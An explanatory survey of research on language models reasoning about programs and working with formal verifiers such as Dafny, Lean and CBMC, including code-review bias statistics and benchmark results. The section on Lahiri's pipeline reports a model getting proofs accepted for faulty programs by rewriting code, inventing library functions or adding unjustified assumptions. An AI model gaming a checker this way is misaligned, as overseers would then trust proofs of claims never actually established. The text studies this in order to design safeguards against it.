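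Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether language models follow unfamiliar rules given in the prompt. The prompt contained the complete rules of a small programming language resembling C. The model had to predict whether a program would run or break a rule, and which rule it would break. In one variant, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that `+` meant subtraction. In another, new symbols such as ★ replaced the familiar ones.

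The best language model tested, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek, scored 99% under the normal rules on short programs written by people. With one way of writing the rules, it scored 98% when they used new symbols but only 77% when familiar symbols swapped meanings. It could evidently apply unfamiliar rules, but was less reliable when they conflicted with what a symbol normally means. Weaker language models had more trouble with the new symbols. All the models tested were open-weight and fairly small, so stronger ones may do better.

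Real code rarely redefines `+`, but it often gives a familiar name to something unusual, as Django does with `format`. A function's name can also mislead by suggesting what the function *should* do when the code does something else. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) show a faulty function called `same_length`, which should report whether any two strings in a list have the same length. It compares each string with itself, so it returns "true" for any list that isn't empty, even for "a", "bb" and "ccc", where the name suggests "false".

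Gu and colleagues asked language models to predict the output of such faulty programs without showing them the task description. Older models, including GPT-3.5, often gave the output of a *correct* program instead, while GPT-4 did so less often. An answer that explains what a function is for without following its steps may contain this error. Removing the comments, renaming the function to `f` and asking again helps.

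### Answering from part of the program

Sometimes the code in the prompt doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, give this example and ask whether the function always returns zero:

```c
int f(struct S *s) {
    int *p = s->a;
    memset(s, 0, sizeof(*s));
    return p[0];
}
```

The `memset` line fills the structure `s` with zeros. If `a` is a list of numbers stored inside `s`, those numbers become zero and so does the result. If `a` is a pointer to numbers stored elsewhere, those numbers keep their values. The definition of `S` isn't shown, so a plain "yes" or "no" depends on an assumption about how `S` stores `a`.

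This problem has wasted the time of the developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. One AI-generated report warned that a line in cURL could copy too much text into a 40-character buffer. The code just above that line stops the function if the text is too long. An overflow would be possible only if another function gave the wrong length or left out the marker at the end of the text, and it does neither. The report's author may not have looked at that other function.

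Liu and colleagues built a tool that tests such claims by asking GPT-5.4 for a *witness*, which consists of the missing parts of the program and an input that triggers the reported bug. The tool then compiles and runs the completed program.

| Claims | Number | Witness found |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerabilities | 50 | 43 |
| cURL reports that the developers rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Short programs with a real bug | 15 | 15 |
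| Short programs without the reported bug | 15 | 7 |

The 11 witnesses for false claims all relied on unrealistic assumptions. For example, one cURL function stores a character without checking whether there is room for it. GPT-5.4 wrote a program that calls this function twice with room for only one character, which causes an overflow. In cURL, however, the caller must check for room first. So even when a witness runs, someone should check whether the same conditions could arise in the real program.

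Adding facts such as "the caller has checked for room" to the prompt eliminated all 11 false witnesses. Liu and colleagues chose those facts to match what the developers intended, so the result shows which preconditions were missing but doesn't show that GPT-5.4 could have discovered them. The tool also found no witness for 7 of the 50 real vulnerabilities, so failing to find one doesn't show that the code is safe.

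### False alarms or false assurance?

A language model can raise a false alarm by rejecting correct code, or give false assurance by accepting faulty code. In a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and the open models leaned towards false assurance. GPT-3.5, for instance, approved a bracket checker that only counted opening and closing brackets, so it would accept "><". On an even mix of correct programs and faulty ones that passed weak checks, the main models in this group were right only about 60% of the time. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and leaned towards neither error.

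Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found a strong bias in the opposite direction. They gave language models a task description and a program and asked whether the program met the requirement. The first four rows below are for HumanEval's Python tasks. The last two come from *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, which repeated the study with six newer language models, a wider set of short programs and corrected labels.

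| Language model | What the prompt requested | Correct code rejected | Faulty code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | verdict | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | verdict, explanation and fix | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | verdict | 26% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | verdict, explanation and fix | 36% | 1% |
| Six from late 2026 | verdict | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Six from late 2026 | verdict, explanation and fix | 5.9% | 0.8% |

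Asking for an explanation and a fix made GPT-4o reject far more correct programs, perhaps because the request implies that something needs fixing. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false alarms by the reason given. They found that 48% were reports of faulty logic, often without an input that would demonstrate the fault. 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, and 13% were reports of a threshold error, such as < instead of ≤, where the code was right.

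Averaged over all the original tests, the longer prompt led language models to reject 60.7% of correct programs. The replication's figure was much lower. Using the original labels, its newer language models rejected 20.3%, so about 40 points of the improvement come from the language models and the test settings. Most of the rest comes from better labels. The original study's code had never run the tests for one of its three benchmarks, and dozens of programs labelled correct had bugs.

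When a language model proposes a fix, Jin and Chen suggest running the tests on both the original program and the fixed one. If the original passes and the fix does no better, the model's complaint is probably baseless. In the replication, this check reversed 62 of 195 false alarms.

So the lean did change after 2024, but so did the test programs. Gu and colleagues' faulty programs were plausible attempts by language models, which are hard to recognise as wrong, while most of Jin and Chen's had small, deliberately inserted bugs. This difference in the kind of bug may explain part of the apparent change.

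Whether a model leans towards false alarms or missed faults also depends on the task. The twelve language models that reviewed chip designs differed widely in how many correct designs they rejected, but eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. GPT-5.6-Sol also leaned heavily towards false alarms when it judged postconditions in Lahiri's study. But with Ugare and Chandra's template, Claude Opus 4.5 more often missed a difference between two patches than reported one that didn't exist.

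Raw counts of mistakes can be misleading when most of the programs tested are faulty. Marinov and colleagues report that the most common error was declaring a faulty program valid, which accounted for 695 of the 822 mistakes their best language model made on one set of programs. But five in six of those programs were faulty, so the model had five times as many chances to make this error as to raise a false alarm. It made the error on about 14% of the faulty programs. If the other 127 mistakes had all been false alarms, the model would have raised them on about 13% of the valid programs.

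### Are the limits fundamental?

Lin and colleagues conclude that the limitations they observed are "fundamental to current LLM architectures" and not specific to particular language models. This conclusion has some merit, because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so an answer of limited length can't work through every case of every program.

But the same kind of limit applies to verifiers. Rice's theorem covers verifiers and language models alike, and an SMT solver can also run out of time when a formula has too many combinations. The air-freight claim is much easier. Checking it takes one multiplication and one comparison, and three of the five language models eventually got it right, so the architecture doesn't make this step impossible.

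Tests of five language models from one period, all answering without tools, also can't show what an architecture will never do. Evidence that accuracy always falls as programs get more complicated would make a stronger argument, but the decline is evidently not the same for every language model. Spiess and colleagues found that average accuracy across 14 language models was 59% when a run involved at most one decision, such as an `if` or another pass through a loop, and 34% when it involved more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline, though its accuracy might still fall on programs larger than CRUXEval's, which are short.

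A verifier that can't settle a question normally returns no verdict, while a language model usually answers anyway. Better language models will leave out fewer cases, but readers may still be unable to tell from an answer's wording that one is missing.

### A short checking routine

Four steps catch many of these errors without a verifier. They work for any conditional claim, and the first is the most useful.

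1. Ask for a witness. If the answer is "no", request one complete input and run the program on it to see whether it really is a counterexample. In the replication of Jin and Chen's study, Claude Haiku did this well for a function that should find the greatest common divisor. It showed that a call with 35 and 21 leads to a call with 14 and 21, which then repeats forever. If the answer is "yes", ask which input comes closest to breaking the claim. For air freight, that is a 24-hour flight, still far below the limit of 72.

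2. Recompute the bounds. List every limit the argument relies on, find the numbers in the code, and do the arithmetic again. Check both ends of each range and the exact threshold. If a limit depends on a function that the prompt didn't include, look up that function.

3. Rephrase the question. Ask "can this ever fail?" instead of "does this always hold?", and mention crashes explicitly. Then replace telling names with neutral ones. None of this changes the program's behaviour, so if the verdict changes, at least one of the answers is wrong.

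4. Repeat the question in a new conversation, where the language model can't see its earlier answer. Treat any disagreement as "unknown". Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, three wrong answers in a row would occur less than 1% of the time. But a language model that misreads a line may misread it the same way every time, so three matching answers can't replace a witness or a recomputed bound.

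## Having a language model drive the verifier

A language model can use a verifier to answer a question about a program instead of answering from the source text. The language model translates the program, writes the property and suggests proof steps, and the verifier accepts or rejects the result. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof. However, the verifier checks only the proof. A language model that also controls the translation or the property can get a proof accepted by changing what is being proved.

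Lahiri tried the simplest version of this arrangement on his 206 short Python programs. He asked GPT-5.6-Sol for a Dafny version of each program that satisfies the postcondition, and let it retry with Dafny's error messages, without any other rules. It produced proofs for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the faulty ones, so a proof was no evidence that the program was correct. The proofs for faulty programs fall into three groups:

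| What the language model did | Share of these proofs |
|---|---|
| rewrote the code | 57% |
| restated the goal using library functions it had invented | 35% |
| assumed what it needed | 8% |

In addition, 56% of them had a precondition that nothing in the task justified.

The claim that the discount function gives at least 20% off every order over 100 is false, but a language model could still produce a file that Dafny accepts. It could rewrite the code so that standard customers get 20% instead of 10%. It could restate the goal by comparing the result with an invented function, `MinimumDiscount`, that returns 10 for standard customers. Or it could add an axiom that every customer is premium.

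When a proof fails because the program has a bug, fixing the bug is a natural reaction, and the language model may do it without trying to cheat. It was told only to produce a file that verifies.

### Fixing the question before the proof

Lahiri's remedy is to settle what the proof is about before the search for it begins. In his pipeline, the language model works through five steps:

1. It describes the library functions that the program uses, such as Python's `sum`, based on their documentation.
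2. It derives preconditions from the task description. For example, "the list must be non-empty" becomes `requires |l| > 0`. The language model hasn't seen the postcondition yet, so it can't choose assumptions that make the proof easier.
3. It translates the program. Every line of the Dafny file carries a tag that either quotes the Python line it came from or marks it as an addition, such as a declaration. The pipeline rejects untagged lines, because rewritten logic could hide in them. Dafny reports only syntax and type errors at this stage, which help the language model write a valid program but not a *correct* one.
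4. It translates the postcondition.
5. It searches for a proof by adding invariants and lemmas. After every change, the pipeline checks that the translated code, the library descriptions, the preconditions and the goal are still the same.

For the function that adds 1 to every number and takes the average, the language model could therefore add the two missing lemmas but couldn't change the function or the claim.

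Each attempt allows ten rounds of proof repair. If they all fail, the language model discards the translation and starts again from the first step, up to five attempts in total. These restarts weaken the protection somewhat, because each new translation of a faulty program might happen to omit the bug.

The same safeguards apply when the pipeline tries to prove that a program fails on a suggested input. The translation stays unchanged, and the pipeline negates the postcondition mechanically. The language model may add only one precondition, which restricts the proof to the suggested input. That precondition can't hide a failure here because it only selects the input to examine.

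Refuting the claim that orders of 100 or more always get a discount would require a precondition that specifies a standard order for exactly 100 and a Dafny proof that the discount is not above 0. This works only if the program always fails on that input. A bug that appears only with certain replies from an outside service needs another method.

### What the pipeline got right and wrong

| Verdict | Issued | Wrong | Precision |
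|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny: correct | 77 | 5 | 94% |
| Dafny: faulty | 53 | 6 | 89% |
| Dafny: both combined | 128 | 10 | 92% |
| CBMC: faulty | 72 | 7 | 90% |

The combined version looks for a refutation first and attempts a proof only if it finds none. It correctly resolved 118 of the 206 programs (57%). CBMC, which searches for failing inputs by itself, refuted 63% of the faulty programs, compared with 46% for Dafny.

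The two separate Dafny rows add up to 130 verdicts but cover only 128 programs, so two programs must have received both a proof and a refutation. A sound verifier can't prove both about the same formal model, so different attempts most likely used different preconditions or types. Trying both to prove and to refute each claim can therefore also reveal an unstable translation.

Most of the wrong verdicts came from preconditions, as the earlier cases showed. In another case, a function writes a number in binary between two copies of "db", so 3 becomes "db11db". For −3 it returns "dbb11db", because Python puts a minus sign in front of the binary number and the function cuts off the wrong characters. Lahiri counts this refutation as a mistake because the task was evidently about non-negative numbers, though its description doesn't exclude negative ones.

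Hiding the postcondition from the language model doesn't always prevent faulty definitions. The model wrote its definition of `max` without the postcondition, but copied the bug from the faulty program it was given.

The test was also fairly easy. Half of the programs have seven lines or fewer, and some postconditions are weak. The one for a sorting function, for example, requires only that the result be as long as the input. The pipeline's 70% proof rate for correct programs therefore doesn't mean it could prove 70% of them *fully* correct.

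Changing the language model made a large difference, even with the same verifier and the same checks:

| Language model | Correct programs proved | Faulty programs "proved" | Faulty programs refuted | Correct programs "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72 | 5 | 47 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56 | 38 | 34 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 12 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

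Forty percent of the programs that GPT-5 mini proved correct were faulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 made few false claims, mostly because its translations rarely passed the type checker and the other checks. So the precision of such a pipeline depends on which language model writes the formal model, no matter how reliable the verifier is.

### CodeLogician's agent

CodeLogician, Lin and colleagues' system, also starts with a translation. Its agent extracts the types and control flow from the Python code and writes a formal model. ImandraX then either *admits* the model or rejects it for inconsistent types, missing definitions or functions that might never finish. The agent uses the error messages to try again, and after a set number of failures it can ask a person for help.

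After ImandraX has admitted the formal model, the agent replaces opaque functions where it can. It then helps write the properties, uses ImandraX to check them or to divide the inputs into regions, and explains the results.

For a project with many files, CodeLogician works out which files import which. If `helpers.py` imports `math_ops.py`, CodeLogician translates `math_ops.py` first so the translation of `helpers.py` can refer to it. When a file changes, CodeLogician updates only the affected translations. It also labels each file by whether its formal model still contains opaque functions, so a reader can see where a proof may depend on unspecified behaviour.

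The main difference from Lahiri's pipeline is that Lin and colleagues use counterexamples to improve the formal model, for instance by adding a missing assumption. Specialists work this way too, and it makes sense if someone reviews each change. Without a reviewer, it allows the same kind of change that made the unrestricted proofs worthless. For example, after a counterexample about a standard customer, an agent could add the assumption "all customers are premium", and the proof would then succeed.

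### Checking the argument afterwards

Another approach lets the language model answer by reading the code and then checks its argument. Sistla and colleagues had a language model restate an agent's explanation as simple facts in Datalog, a logic programming language. A Datalog engine then tested whether the conclusion followed from those facts.

They first applied this to 20 real bugs in which a C++ program used a variable that had never received a value. A complete explanation must include the place where the variable has no value, the place where the program uses it, and a path between the two. If any of these facts is missing from the list, the engine doesn't confirm the explanation.

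The agent explained each of the 20 bugs five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The engine confirmed only 18 of them, mainly because the restatements left out facts from the explanations. Restating each explanation five times and pooling the facts raised the number confirmed to 36, with at least one for 13 of the bugs. The engine confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations.

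However, Sistla and colleagues didn't check whether the facts the agent stated were true of the code. If the agent wrongly states that a value flows from one line to another, the argument can still pass. They left that check to future work.

They also tested the agent on 20 questions about whether two pieces of code are equivalent. The agent answered 8 wrongly, and the check caught 6 of these mistakes. In one, the agent had said that the string-search loop discussed earlier was equivalent to a safe version with its two conditions swapped.

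The check returned "not equivalent" for 17 of the 20 pairs, including five of the eight that were equivalent, such as a `switch` statement rewritten with `if` and `else`. A rule that always returned "not equivalent" would have caught the same six mistakes, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Unlike that rule, the check also confirmed three equivalent pairs, and it confirmed none that differed.

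### Suggesting invariants and loop bounds

The safest role for a language model is to suggest one missing piece of a proof about the original program. It has no formal model to write and no claim to restate, so it can't change the question. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, give the example of this loop in C:

```c
int x = 10;
while (x < N)
    x += 7;
assert(x != 700);
```

`x` takes the values 10, 17, 24 and so on, up to a limit that depends on `N`. A language model might suggest the invariant that dividing `x` by 7 always leaves a remainder of 3. The verifier UAutomizer then checks in parallel whether the invariant is true and whether the claim holds if we assume the invariant.

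| Is the invariant true? | Does the claim hold, assuming the invariant? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| proved | proved | the claim is true |
| any answer | refuted | the claim is false |
| anything else | | no verdict |

Here UAutomizer can prove both, because 700 is divisible by 7. The second row is valid even if the invariant is wrong. Assuming an invariant only removes some of the program's possible runs, so any violation that remains is also a violation in the original program. A true but weak invariant, such as *x* > 0, is harmless but doesn't help.

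Wei and colleagues tested nine language models on 866 programs from SV-COMP. For 710 of them, the best model, GPT-5.2, suggested an invariant that UAutomizer could prove, but many of those invariants were of little use. With a one-minute limit, GPT-5.2's suggestions helped UAutomizer solve 21 programs that it hadn't solved alone, and with a 500-second limit they helped it solve only one more.

The main benefit is speed. In Wei's thesis, one suggestion made verification at least 1.2 times as fast for 81 programs, compared with 39 for LEMUR, an earlier system that uses the same verifier. Picking the best of eight suggestions raised the number to 99.

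The same method can also prove that a program terminates. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* describes LIFT, a system in which a language model suggests an upper limit on how many times a loop can run. A checker then tests the limit, and if the limit is wrong or too hard to check, the language model gets feedback and tries again. Any correct limit proves that the loop stops, even if the limit is far too high. LIFT proved termination for 152 of 171 programs.

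Another way to prove termination is to find a *measure*, a whole number that gets smaller at every step and can't go below zero. In Python, an example from Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, would be:

```python
def f(x, y):
    if x < 0:
        return []
    return f(x + y, y - 1)
```

Here `x` can rise at first, and `y` falls without any lower limit, so neither works as a measure. But (*y* + 1)<sup>2</sup> + 2*x* does. It can't be negative while *x* is at least 0, and it falls by exactly 1 with each call:

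| Call | *x* | *y* | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | −3 | 4 |
| 6 | −3 | −4 | *x* is negative, so the function stops |

Medley and Manolios had two open-weight language models suggest measures for the theorem prover ACL2s to check. If a measure fails, ACL2s looks for an input on which the measure doesn't get smaller and returns it as a counterexample. The language models often failed on simple combinations of functions that they could handle separately. ACL2s therefore splits each function into its basic loops, and the language model suggests a measure for each loop. The combined system solved 39% more problems than the better language model alone and more than three times as many as ACL2s alone.

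### Writing whole proofs

In 2025, language models still failed at many proofs about code. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave many steps to an SMT solver, while Lean usually needs a more detailed proof. The Lean tasks included Verina, a set of 189 small programming problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the nine language models together solved 25.4% of them.

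Verina can also supply the program, leaving only the proof to write. This version is now essentially solved. In November 2026, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues reported in *Eureka* proofs for 188 of the 189 tasks and a refutation of the last, which lacked a necessary precondition. They used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight language model not specially trained for proofs, at an average cost of about 6 cents per task. The same model wrote both the program and the proof for all 77 tasks in the AlgoVeri benchmark.

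In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) used their verifier to translate the claims about 1,007 Rust programs from programming contests into 1,325 Lean theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of the theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

One of the programs reverses the digits of a number by moving them from `cur` to `res`. For 123, the two variables go from 123 and 0 to 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, and finally 0 and 321. Claude Opus 5.5 found the invariant that completing the reversal from any of these pairs gives the same answer. The benchmark's own proof uses nearly the same invariant, but the agent had not been shown that proof.

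When VeriContest came out in May 2026, the best language model proved only 14% of the programs on its first attempt. That test used Verus instead of Lean and allowed no corrections, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the Lean results. But when Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 programs with the longest Verus proofs, it failed on only one, so the switch to Lean probably explains little of the improvement. The choice of model again mattered a great deal. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in all 43 attempts, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting except the lowest.

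Memorised proofs don't explain all of this success. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) includes 72 lemmas with no previous proof in Lean, and an agent proved every one, 90% on the first attempt. The lemmas had counterparts in another proof language, though, so the underlying arguments may have been familiar.

Eureka and the VeriContest system also check that the theorem exactly matches the original, and they reject proofs that have gaps or use axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

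### Stating the right claim

Now that proofs are this easy to produce, the harder problem is making sure they prove the right thing. Even carefully built benchmarks contain wrong specifications. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the company's AI system, Aristotle, proved 160 of Verina's specifications and showed that 23 were false. Ganguly and colleagues' system later proved 188 of the 189, so at least 22 of the false statements must have changed by then.

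One of the false specifications was for a program that returns the *k* most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample is the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with *k* = 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, and the postcondition requires an order for such ties that the program doesn't always follow. Harmonic blames the postcondition, but if the order of ties mattered to the user, the program would be at fault.

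Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found even more problems in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks in Lean. They used AI agents to audit its reference specifications and judged 80 of them arguably wrong. On the tasks with sound specifications, the agents succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

A specification can also be correct but leave out something important. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes satisfy the specifications in Verina and AlgoVeri with programs that take exponential time, because the specifications don't rule this out.

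Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* tests whether AI agents can choose the right claims themselves. The agent receives a Python program and has to write a Lean version with tests, specifications and theorems. One program checks whether data will fit in a buffer before copying it there, and stops with an error if it won't.

The important claim is that if the copy succeeds, the source is no longer than the destination. An agent that describes only what the function returns would miss the reason for the length check.

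Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 always produced files that Lean accepted, but their theorems covered only about 10% of the claims in the reference files. The highest coverage of any system tested was 15.6%. A language model estimated coverage, and in a separate test, a similar grader's scores correlated only moderately (0.61) with human scores.

Sosso and colleagues got much better results with language models of the same generation, including GPT-5.4. Their agents wrote arguably valid specifications for up to 98.8% of CLEVER's tasks. The tasks and the grading probably explain most of the difference. CLEVER describes what each function should do, and any defensible reading of that description passed the audit. In VeriBench, the agent has to work out from the code which claims matter, and it gets no credit for a true theorem that isn't in the reference file. Language models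 therefore seem much better at formalising a stated requirement than at guessing which requirements someone cares about.

The translation needs checking even when every proof succeeds. Serbanuta and colleagues restated all of VeriContest's specifications for their own verifier and tested 658 of them on correct answers and on wrong ones that a good specification must reject. They reviewed only a sample of 40 from another 178, and reviewed or tested each of the remaining 171. They found no errors. They also ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases in total, and the results always matched those of the original Rust programs. They did not run this test on the other 902 translations. Those came from a tool with fixed rules, which makes isolated mistakes less likely, but 27 of the 1,007 problems needed changes to the code or the specification before the tools could translate them.
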